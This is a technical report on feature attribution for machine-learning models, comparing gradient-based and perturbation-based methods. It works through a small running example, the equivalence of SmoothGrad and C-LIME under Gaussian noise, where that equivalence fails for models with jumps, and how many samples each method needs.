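# How perturbation-based and gradient-based explanations are connected, and how stable they are

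## Two ways to measure which input features matter

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model, without altering the model. If the input is a photograph, the features are usually its pixels. If it is a loan application, they are quantities such as income and age. The model takes in these features as numbers and returns another number, such as a score for the class "gazelle". A large neural network performs millions of arithmetic operations to get from the input to the score, and nobody can tell from the trained parameters alone which pixels the score depended on.

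A trained model is a function $f$ that maps $d$ input numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to one output score. A classifier with many classes has many outputs, and the user picks one, usually the score of the predicted class. A feature attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature.

Researchers intend such lists mostly for professionals who must decide whether to trust a prediction, such as the doctors, judges and loan officers named in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). Developers also use attributions to find faults. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that was trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The attributions showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of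 them in the atheism class. A developer who looked only at the accuracy would have missed this. The example comes from the inventors of an attribution method, so it is evidence of what an attribution can reveal but hardly any evidence of how often practitioners rely on one.

### Baselines, masks and a small example

A model with $d$ inputs needs $d$ numbers, so to test it without a feature, a user must replace that feature's value with another. The replacement values come from a reference input called the baseline, written $x'$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a black image for vision networks and a vector of zeros for text networks, and advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the average of the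 data, a blurred copy of the image, and random draws from the training set.

A mask $z$ is a vector of $d$ zeros and ones. A one keeps the feature's value and a zero swaps in the baseline value, which gives the masked input

$$x_z = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot x',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

One small function will serve as the running example throughout:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2, \qquad x = (2, 3), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

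With two features there are four masks. Keeping both features gives the output at the input, $f(2, 3) = 4 \cdot 3 = 12$. Keeping only $x_1$ gives $f(2, 0) = 0$, keeping only $x_2$ gives $f(0, 3) = 0$, and keeping neither gives the output at the baseline, $f(0, 0) = 0$.

### Gradient-based methods

Gradient-based methods compute an attribution from derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The simplest is the plain gradient:

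$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. Its argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. Back-propagation, which is also used to compute derivatives during training, computes all $d$ entries in a single backward pass.

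In the running example, the partial derivatives are $2 x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2$, so the gradient at $(2, 3)$ is $(12, 4)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.12, and raising $x_2$ by the same amount raises it by 0.04.

These numbers are slopes, and slopes depend on units: a length in centimetres gets a hundredth of the score that the same length gets in metres. Gradient × Input removes the dependence by multiplying each slope by the feature's value:

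$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. In the example, the product is $(2 \cdot 12, \; 3 \cdot 4) = (24, 12)$. The main argument for multiplying is that in a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is exactly the term that feature $i$ adds to the score. The argument against it is that a feature with value zero always gets an attribution of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black pixels have the value 0, the attribution for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

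Both methods read the slope at a single point, and the slope of a deep network at a single point can be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to an image, too little for a person to see, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

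$$\phi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the pictures beyond 50 copies. They judged the pictures by eye because there is no known right answer to compare them with, so these settings produce tidy images but may not suit other purposes.

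Erratic slopes are one difficulty and flat ones are another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is Gradient × Input, although the feature is responsible for the whole of the output. Integrated Gradients, which they introduced in 2017, collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

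$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr) \, d\alpha.$$

For the flat function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the function's output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, provided $f$ is differentiable almost everywhere. In practice, a sum over $m$ points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was more strongly non-linear. In the running example, the two attributions must add up to 12, and a later section works out the split.

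### Perturbation-based methods

Perturbation-based methods run the model on changed copies of the input and compare the outputs, without derivatives. The oldest of those in this text is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable class became "tennis ball". The version for single features replaces one value at a time with its baseline value:

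$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i').$$

For the example, occlusion gives $12 - f(0, 3) = 12$ for $x_1$ and $12 - f(2, 0) = 12$ for $x_2$, so the attribution is $(12, 12)$. The scores add up to twice the output because the two features are multiplied, and removing either one makes the product zero. When features are redundant, the scores can add up to less than the output. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with the same baseline, occlusion gives both features a score of zero, because the output stays at 1 when only one is removed. A method has to remove features in groups to detect these effects.

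LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does so at random. The user first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. The algorithm then draws $N$ random masks over these parts, runs the model on each masked input, and gives each result a weight that shrinks with the distance $D$ between the masked input and the original. Finally it fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares:

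$$\min_w \; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi(z_k) \bigl( f(x_{z_k}) - w \cdot z_k \bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left( -D(x, x_z)^2 / \sigma^2 \right).$$

The fitted weights $w$ are the explanation. To keep it short, the algorithm first selects at most $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then fits only those. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about the limits of this. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, no linear fit may be faithful to it, and if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain why. (C-LIME, a variant by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, uses Gaussian noise where LIME uses masks.)

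The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the players. Applied to a model, it starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one after another. Each feature gets credit for the change in output at its turn. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all $d!$ orders. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Then

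$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr),$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores account for the full output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes in such a way that the feature's effect grows or stays the same on every mask. Their own $v(S)$ is the expected output given the features in $S$. A fixed baseline is a simpler stand-in for it, and not always an accurate one.

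Lundberg and Lee also showed that the Shapley value solves a regression of the LIME kind, if one drops the limit on the number of parts and changes the weights. *shapr* (2025), which documents a software package of that name, traces the regression form back to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The weight of a mask that keeps $|z|$ features is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|} \, |z| \, (d - |z|)}.$$

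With four features, masks that keep one or three of them get weight 1/4, and masks that keep two get 1/8. The weight increases as a mask gets closer to keeping none or all of the features, whereas LIME's falls steadily with distance from the input. Masks that keep none or all of the features get infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) constrains the linear model to match the true output on these two masks, while *shapr* replaces the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

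KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of masks. An alternative is to average over a sample of feature orders. In an early version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on a decision tree over 10 features and on another that used 3 of 100 features. The regression came much closer to the true values. They also found that replacing the Shapley weights with LIME's noticeably changed the attributions for non-linear effects.

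### What each method costs

| Method | What the model receives | Evaluations | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the input | 1 gradient | $d$ slopes |
| Gradient × Input | the input | 1 gradient | $d$ slopes times feature values |
| SmoothGrad | $n$ noisy copies | $n$ gradients, often 50 | $d$ averaged slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | $m$ points between baseline and input | $m$ gradients, often 20 to 300 | $d$ scores that sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
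| Occlusion | the input, and one copy per feature without that feature | $d + 1$ outputs | $d$ drops in output |
| LIME | $N$ masked copies | $N$ outputs, for example 5,000 | at most $K$ weights |
| Shapley value, exact | every masked copy | $2^d$ outputs | $d$ scores that sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| KernelSHAP | a sample of masked copies | as many outputs as the user can afford | $d$ estimates with the same sum |

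A gradient takes a backward pass as well as a forward pass, but the number of features affects the total computation more. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient methods need only one or a few passes, while perturbing each feature takes a number of runs at least proportional to the number of features, $d$. Occluding a 100 × 100 image one pixel at a time takes 10,001 runs, including one on the original image. Computing exact Shapley values for its pixels is infeasible, since even 20 features require 1,048,576 runs.

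Perturbation methods have the advantage of working on any model that produces an output. A random forest combines many decision trees, and its output is a step function of its inputs, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME can still explain its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 masks. Explaining a prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

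### Three answers for one prediction

For the same function at the same point, the plain gradient gives $(12, 4)$, Gradient × Input gives $(24, 12)$ and occlusion gives $(12, 12)$. The score for $x_1$ is three times the score for $x_2$ with the gradient, twice with Gradient × Input, and equal with occlusion. None of the three attributions adds up to the output of 12.

Gradient × Input and occlusion are both meant to measure how much the output drops when a feature is set to zero. Both give 12 for $x_2$, because $f$ is linear in $x_2$ and the slope stays the same as $x_2$ goes to zero. They disagree on $x_1$ because $f$ is curved in $x_1$. Extending the slope at $x_1 = 2$ back to zero predicts an output of $12 - 24 = -12$, but the true output there is 0. Masking can also miss differences that gradients detect. The function $2 x_1 x_2$ has the same output as $x_1^2 x_2$ on all four masked inputs,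 so no method that uses only those masks can tell the two apart, even though their gradients at $(2, 3)$ are $(6, 4)$ and $(12, 4)$.

With real models, the person reading the explanation usually has no such check. Han and colleagues call these conflicts the disagreement problem, and report that practitioners settle them by rules of thumb such as personal preference. To choose on a better basis, practitioners would first need to know when the two families agree. Gradient × Input and occlusion give the same result for a linear model and a zero baseline. One of the two questions in the rest of this report is how much of that agreement carries over to nonlinear models, and between which methods.

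The other question is whether an explanation survives a small change of input. Moving the example from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 3)$ shifts the gradient from $(12, 4)$ to $(12.6, 4.41)$, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. Explanations of deep networks can be much less stable. Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which a tiny change to the input drastically changed the explanation. A loan officer who gets very different explanations for two applicants with almost the same figures has little reason to rely on either.

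## Why averaged gradients and a fitted linear model give the same answer

SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input. C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on such copies and needs no derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same expected output if they use the same Gaussian noise. Write $a$ for a noisy copy, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

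$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]}_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \; = \; \underbrace{w^*}_{\text{C-LIME}} \; = \; \Sigma^{-1} \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

Each entry of the vector $\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$ is the covariance between one feature's noisy value and the model's output. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every feature, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ and the score of feature $i$ is $\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a)) / \sigma^2$. A feature gets a high score if the output tends to be high on the noisy copies where the feature is high.

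The equation describes an unlimited number of copies, and the next section covers how many are enough in practice. It holds for ReLU networks but fails for decision trees, so Agarwal and colleagues are too broad in stating it for every function $f$ from $d$ numbers to one number. The proof shows why the two cases differ.

### How C-LIME differs from LIME

Because C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the feature values where LIME uses masks, it only makes sense for continuous features. Agarwal and colleagues make three more changes:

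- C-LIME has no distance weights. Gaussian noise already puts most copies close to the input, so every copy counts equally.
- It fits only linear models, whereas the general definition of LIME allows any class of simple models.
- It has no penalty for complexity, so nothing pushes the explanation towards a few features.

They also leave out a step in LIME's standard software, which by default discretises the features (replaces numerical values with ranges) before the fit.

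Dropping the distance weights costs less than one might expect. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, a generalisation of LIME, show that a weighted fit on samples from one distribution is the same as an unweighted fit on samples from another, whose density is proportional to the old density times the weight. For instance, suppose a user draws Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ and weights each copy by $\exp(-\|a - x\|^2 / \tau^2)$. The product of the two is again a Gaussian, with

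$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{2}{\tau^2}.$$

Setting $s^2 = 2$ and $\tau^2 = 4$ gives $\sigma^2 = 1$. A user can therefore get the effect of Gaussian weights in C-LIME by choosing a smaller $\sigma$.

### The linear fit

C-LIME looks for the intercept $b$ and the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[ \bigl( f(a) - b - w \cdot (a - x) \bigr)^2 \bigr].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. Since $a - x$ averages to zero, this gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, so the intercept is the average output over the neighbourhood and generally differs from $f(x)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the normal equations of least squares:

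$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[ (a - x)(a - x)^\top \bigr] \, w = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ (a - x)\bigl( f(a) - b \bigr) \bigr].$$

The matrix on the left is the covariance of the noise, $\Sigma$, and the vector on the right is $\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the formula in the theorem. This half of the proof also works for discontinuous models and non-Gaussian noise, as long as the noise has mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix and the averages are finite.

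An implementation should either fit an intercept or subtract $x$ from the copies first. For a constant model $f = 1$ at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 1$, the best line through the origin has slope $\mathbb{E}[a] / \mathbb{E}[a^2] = 2/5$, even though the feature has no effect. Tan and colleagues fit no intercept but measure the copies relative to $x$, so their shorter proof gives the same weights.

### Stein's lemma

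The half about SmoothGrad rests on an identity now called Stein's lemma. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, used it to estimate the error of statistical estimators. For a standard normal variable $Z$ and a suitable function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \, h(Z)] = \mathbb{E}[h'(Z)].$$

The proof is a single integration by parts. The standard normal density $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2} / \sqrt{2\pi}$ has the derivative $\varphi'(z) = -z \varphi(z)$, so

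$$\int h'(z) \varphi(z) \, dz = -\int h(z) \varphi'(z) \, dz = \int z \, h(z) \varphi(z) \, dz.$$

Under the lemma's conditions, the density shrinks much faster than $h$ can grow, so the boundary terms vanish. In words, the average slope of a function under Gaussian noise equals the covariance between the noise and the function's value.

To get from here to $d$ features, write the noisy copy as $a = x + Az$, where the entries of $z$ are independent standard normal variables and $A$ is a matrix with $A A^\top = \Sigma$. Apply the lemma to one entry of $z$ at a time, holding the others fixed, and use the chain rule:

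$$\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)) = A \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[ z f(x + Az) \bigr] = A A^\top \, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma \, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)].$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives SmoothGrad on one side and the C-LIME formula on the other.

The average gradient and the fitted slope agree for all suitable functions only if the noise is Gaussian, because the converse of Stein's lemma is also true, as *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) mentions. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, with noise $a$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the average gradient is $\mathbb{E}[3a^2] = 1$, while the fitted slope is $\mathbb{E}[a^4] / \mathbb{E}[a^2] = (1/5) / (1/3) = 0.6$. Gaussian noise with the same variance of one third gives 1 for both.

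### The running example

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, with independent noise of $\sigma = 1$ on each input, SmoothGrad averages the gradient $(2 a_1 a_2, \; a_1^2)$ over the noisy inputs $(a_1, a_2)$. The first entry averages to $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 12$, because the two noises are independent, and the second to $2^2 + 1 = 5$.

For C-LIME, write $a_1 = 2 + u$ and $a_2 = 3 + v$. Then the output is

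$$f(a) = 12 + 12u + 4v + 3u^2 + 4uv + u^2 v.$$

The covariance with $u$ is 12, since every other term averages to zero when multiplied by $u$. The covariance with $v$ is 5, with 4 coming from the term $4v$ and 1 from $u^2 v$. So C-LIME also returns $(12, 5)$, whereas the plain gradient is $(12, 4)$.

The extra 1 comes from the noise. In general, both methods return $(12, \; 4 + \sigma^2)$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, this result approaches the plain gradient, and Tan and colleagues show that this holds in general. As $\sigma$ grows, the score for $x_2$ rises, and it exceeds the score for $x_1$ once $\sigma$ is above $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. The two methods agree at every noise level, but the ranking they give depends on $\sigma$, so a user who reports either explanation should also report $\sigma$.

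The noise also doesn't have to be independent across features. If the two noises have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the covariances with the output are $(15.5, \; 11.5)$. Part of the covariance for $x_2$ arises only because $x_2$ tends to rise when $x_1$ does. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes this part and leaves $(13, 5)$, which is again the average gradient. Its first component is $\mathbb{E}[2 a_1 a_2] = 2 \, (6 + 0.5) = 13$.

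What the theorem adds to SmoothGrad, whose inventors judged it by eye, is a definite meaning. Its scores are the slopes of the linear model that best fits $f$ in the Gaussian neighbourhood, in the sense of least squared error. In the example with independent noise, that linear model is

$$15 + 12 \, (a_1 - 2) + 5 \, (a_2 - 3),$$

and its mean squared error over the noisy copies is 36. The tangent plane at $(2, 3)$, with slopes $(12, 4)$ and height 12, has a mean squared error of 46. The tangent plane is exact at the input itself and the fitted plane is better on average around it.

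A squared error of 36 is still a typical miss of 6 on an output that averages 15, so even the best linear fit can be poor. The theorem does not rule this out. SmoothGrad and C-LIME estimate the same quantity when run on the same network with the same noise, so agreement between them is weak evidence for either. It suggests that the number of noisy copies was large enough, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful.

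### The gradient of a blurred model

The same quantity has a third description, which is perhaps the easiest to remember. Replace the model's output at each point with the average output over noisy copies of that point:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This blurs the model as a Gaussian filter blurs a photograph, but it averages over possible inputs instead of neighbouring pixels. Both SmoothGrad and C-LIME then return the plain gradient of $f_\sigma$. For the running example, the blurred function is $f_\sigma(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2 + \sigma^2) \, x_2$, and its gradient at $(2, 3)$ with $\sigma = 1$ is $(12, 5)$.

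There are two ways to differentiate the blurred model. One can move the derivative inside the average, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)]$, the formula for SmoothGrad. Or one can write the average as an integral of $f(a)$ against the Gaussian density centred at $x$, and differentiate the density. The derivative of that density with respect to its centre is the density times $(a - x)/\sigma^2$, so

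$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[ (a - x) f(a) \bigr],$$

which is the formula for C-LIME. The second way never differentiates $f$, so it works even for models that have no useful derivatives.

Researchers in optimisation use the second formula to estimate gradients when they can evaluate a function but cannot differentiate it. Nesterov and Spokoiny studied algorithms of this kind, and in reinforcement learning the same idea goes by the name REINFORCE. One common version draws a noise vector $\varepsilon$, computes

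$$\frac{f(x + \varepsilon) - f(x)}{\sigma^2} \, \varepsilon,$$

and averages over many draws. Subtracting $f(x)$ leaves the expected value unchanged, because the noise averages to zero, and usually makes the estimate less erratic. In the running example, the draw $\varepsilon = (0.5, -1)$ gives $f(2.5, 2) - 12 = 0.5$ and hence the estimate $(0.25, -0.5)$, which is nowhere near $(12, 5)$. Only the average over many draws gets there. C-LIME differs slightly, since it fits a regression to the copies and so divides by the covariance that they happen to have. With unlimited copies the difference disappears.

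*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares averaged gradients with estimates from function values for robots and other physical systems, where a simulator can supply exact derivatives. It finds that averaged gradients often, but not always, vary less from sample to sample. It also proves that the estimate from function values has the right expected value even if the function jumps. The corresponding proof for averaged gradients requires, among other conditions, that the dynamics be locally Lipschitz, meaning that around every point there is some limit on how steep the function can get. A later paper, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), repeats the warning about discontinuities. The mathematics applies directly to explanations, including the exception for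 jumps, although none of this work is about them.

### A model with a jump

Suppose the model is a step function of one feature that outputs 0 for $x < 0$ and 1 for $x \geq 0$, and we explain it at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$.

Each noisy copy lands on a flat stretch, where the gradient is 0, unless it lands exactly at 0, which has probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0.

C-LIME returns the covariance between the noise and the output. The output is 1 for positive noise and 0 for negative noise, so

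$$w^* = \mathbb{E}[a \, f(a)] = \int_0^\infty a \, \frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, da = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40.$$

Readers can check this in a spreadsheet by drawing 1,000 standard normal numbers, labeling the positive ones 1 and the rest 0, and fitting a straight line to the labels. The slope will be within 0.02 of 0.40 about 19 times out of 20. The average gradient of the 0/1 function itself is exactly 0 every time.

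So the two methods disagree for this model, and taking more samples will not fix this. C-LIME returns the gradient of the blurred step, while SmoothGrad assigns no importance to the model's only feature. Suh and colleagues, who use the same step function as their counterexample, point out that the averaged gradient also has zero variance here. A user who checked the spread across copies to see whether SmoothGrad had converged would find no variation, even though the value is wrong.

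The gap has an exact formula. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* extends Stein's lemma to functions of one variable that are well-behaved apart from jumps at points $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$. In the notation used here, the result is

$$w^* = \mathbb{E}[f'(a)] + \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^m \varphi\!\left( \frac{\delta_k - x}{\sigma} \right) \bigl( \text{height of the jump at } \delta_k \bigr).$$

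C-LIME thus equals SmoothGrad plus a weighted sum of the jumps, with the most weight on those near the input. For the step at 0, the extra term at $x = 0$ is $0.40 / \sigma$. It grows to about 4 when $\sigma = 0.1$, because a line fitted to a narrower neighbourhood of the jump is steeper. At $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the jump is ten standard deviations away and both methods return almost zero.

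A decision tree consists entirely of jumps. Consider a small tree that outputs 1 if $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_2 \geq 1$, and 0 otherwise, at the input $(0, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$. SmoothGrad returns $(0, 0)$. C-LIME returns

$$\bigl( \varphi(0) \cdot P(a_2 \geq 1), \; \varphi(1) \cdot P(a_1 \geq 0) \bigr) \approx (0.06, \; 0.12).$$

The higher score for $x_2$ makes sense because $x_2$ is the feature whose current value keeps the output at 0. The same applies to random forests, and to neural networks when the user explains the predicted label (0 or 1) instead of the probability behind it.

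### What Stein's lemma requires

The proof fails to exclude the step function because Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for any function whose derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average size. The step function meets both conditions, since its derivative is 0 everywhere except at one point. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* gives the condition the lemma needs, absolute continuity.

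*Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021) gives the formal definition: for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, on any finite collection of non-overlapping intervals with total length below $\delta$, the function's total change is below $\epsilon$. The step function fails this test because it changes by 1 on any interval around 0, however short. On a bounded interval, a function meets the definition exactly when it can be recovered by integrating its derivative, which is what integration by parts assumes. For Stein's lemma, it is enough that the property holds on every bounded interval, as it does for $x_1^2 \, x_2$ along each feature. With several features, the function must have the property along almost every line parallel to an axis.

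A ReLU network satisfies the condition. Each unit computes $\max(s, 0)$ for some weighted sum $s$, so the network is continuous and made up of finitely many linear pieces. The corners between pieces do not violate the condition, because the slope changes there but the output does not jump. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used small networks with ELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU. These networks also satisfy the condition, so the experiments support the theorem for such models but could not have revealed the exception.

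The equation also holds for functions with jumps if we use a more general notion of derivative. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) states Stein's lemma for distributional derivatives, under which the derivative of the step function is an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 at the jump. The average of that spike under the Gaussian density is $\varphi(0) \approx 0.40$, which agrees with C-LIME. In practice, however, the averaged gradient is still 0 no matter how many copies are sampled, because the software evaluates the ordinary derivative at each copy and returns 0.

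Very steep continuous models cause a related problem. If the jump is replaced by a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, centred on 0, the model is continuous, so the theorem applies and SmoothGrad's expected value is again 0.40. But the slope is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and a copy with $\sigma = 1$ lands on the ramp with probability about 0.0004. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad returns 0 in 98% of runs and usually 20 in the rest. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, since the estimate has the right expected value but is wrong in almost every finite sample. A network that has learned a nearly sharp threshold could behave like this, although how often real networks do is an empirical question.

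### Penalties and sums of models

C-LIME has no penalty, but LIME's users often want one. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \|w\|^2$ to the squared error, which discourages large weights. Agarwal and colleagues show that the solution becomes

$$w^*_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

With independent noise of equal variance, this multiplies every score by $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + \lambda)$. In the running example with $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the scores halve from $(12, 5)$ to $(6, 2.5)$, and the ranking stays the same. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the same penalty, about 1% of each score is left. A penalty that has little effect with wide noise can therefore shrink the scores almost to zero with narrow noise. If the noise is correlated, the penalty also changes the proportions between the scores. With correlation 0.5 as above, they go from $(13, 5)$ to about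 $(6.7, 4.1)$. In either case, the penalised weights no longer equal SmoothGrad. The formula applies only to ridge regression, so it does not cover the Lasso step that the original LIME uses to select its $K$ parts.

The unpenalised formula is linear in the model. For any two models $f$ and $g$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the explanation of $\alpha f + \beta g$ is $\alpha$ times the explanation of $f$ plus $\beta$ times the explanation of $g$. This follows from the linearity of covariance. It saves work with ensembles, because the explanation of an average of ten networks is the average of their ten explanations. A user can also explain why a classifier scored an image higher for "dog" than for "wolf" by subtracting the "wolf" explanation from the "dog" explanation. With a finite number of copies, linearity holds exactly only if the user reuses the same copies for every model.

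Agarwal and colleagues also show that both methods return a multiple of the weights $\theta$ for models of the form $f(x) = g(\theta \cdot x)$, such as logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a smooth curve. For a purely linear model, the multiple is 1. This result is a modest sanity check, since a method that failed it would be hard to defend. It also implies that neither method gives short explanations. If a linear model has a hundred nonzero weights, both methods give a hundred nonzero scores.

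### Why the theorem leaves out LIME with masks

The theorem is proved for C-LIME and does not cover standard LIME. The printed equation has "LIME" where the proof has "C-LIME", so readers could easily think the result applies to the standard method.

The least-squares half of the proof still holds for random masks. The coefficients of a linear fit with an intercept and no penalty are still the inverse of the masks' covariance matrix times the covariance between mask and output. Stein's lemma fails, because a mask takes only the values 0 and 1, and the model's slope at the masked inputs does not determine how much the output changes between them.

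The running example shows that no similar theorem holds for masks. At $(2, 3)$, LIME gives the same explanation for $x_1^2 \, x_2$ and $2 x_1 x_2$ for any choice of weights and penalty, because the masked outputs are identical. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ gives $(12, 5)$ for the first function and $(6, 4)$ for the second.

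## How many samples each method needs

SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations have the same expected value, but users run both methods on a finite number of random noisy copies, so each explanation differs from that value and varies between runs. Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of copies needed for an explanation to be within a distance $\epsilon$ of its expected value with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

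For SmoothGrad, suppose the length of the gradient never exceeds $G$. Then it is enough to draw

$$n \geq C \left( \frac{G}{\epsilon} \right)^2 \ln \frac{d}{\delta}$$

copies, where $C$ is a constant that they leave unspecified. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, while the number of features $d$ enters only through a logarithm. The printed proof treats one feature at a time, which strictly would cost an extra factor of $d$, but the result is correct. A standard inequality for averages of bounded vectors removes $d$ altogether and supplies the constant:

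$$n \geq \left( \frac{G}{\epsilon} \right)^2 \left( 1 + \sqrt{2 \ln (1/\delta)} \right)^2.$$

For an error of at most a tenth of $G$ with 95% probability, this comes to about 1,200 copies.

The bound for C-LIME assumes outputs between $-1$ and $1$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$n \geq C \, \frac{d \, \ln(d/\delta)}{\min\bigl( \epsilon \sigma^2, \; \epsilon \sigma^3 / \|x\|, \; \|x\|, \; 1/\sigma^2 \bigr)^2},$$

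where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input vector. Compared with SmoothGrad, there is an extra factor of $d$ and a strong dependence on $\sigma$ and $\|x\|$.

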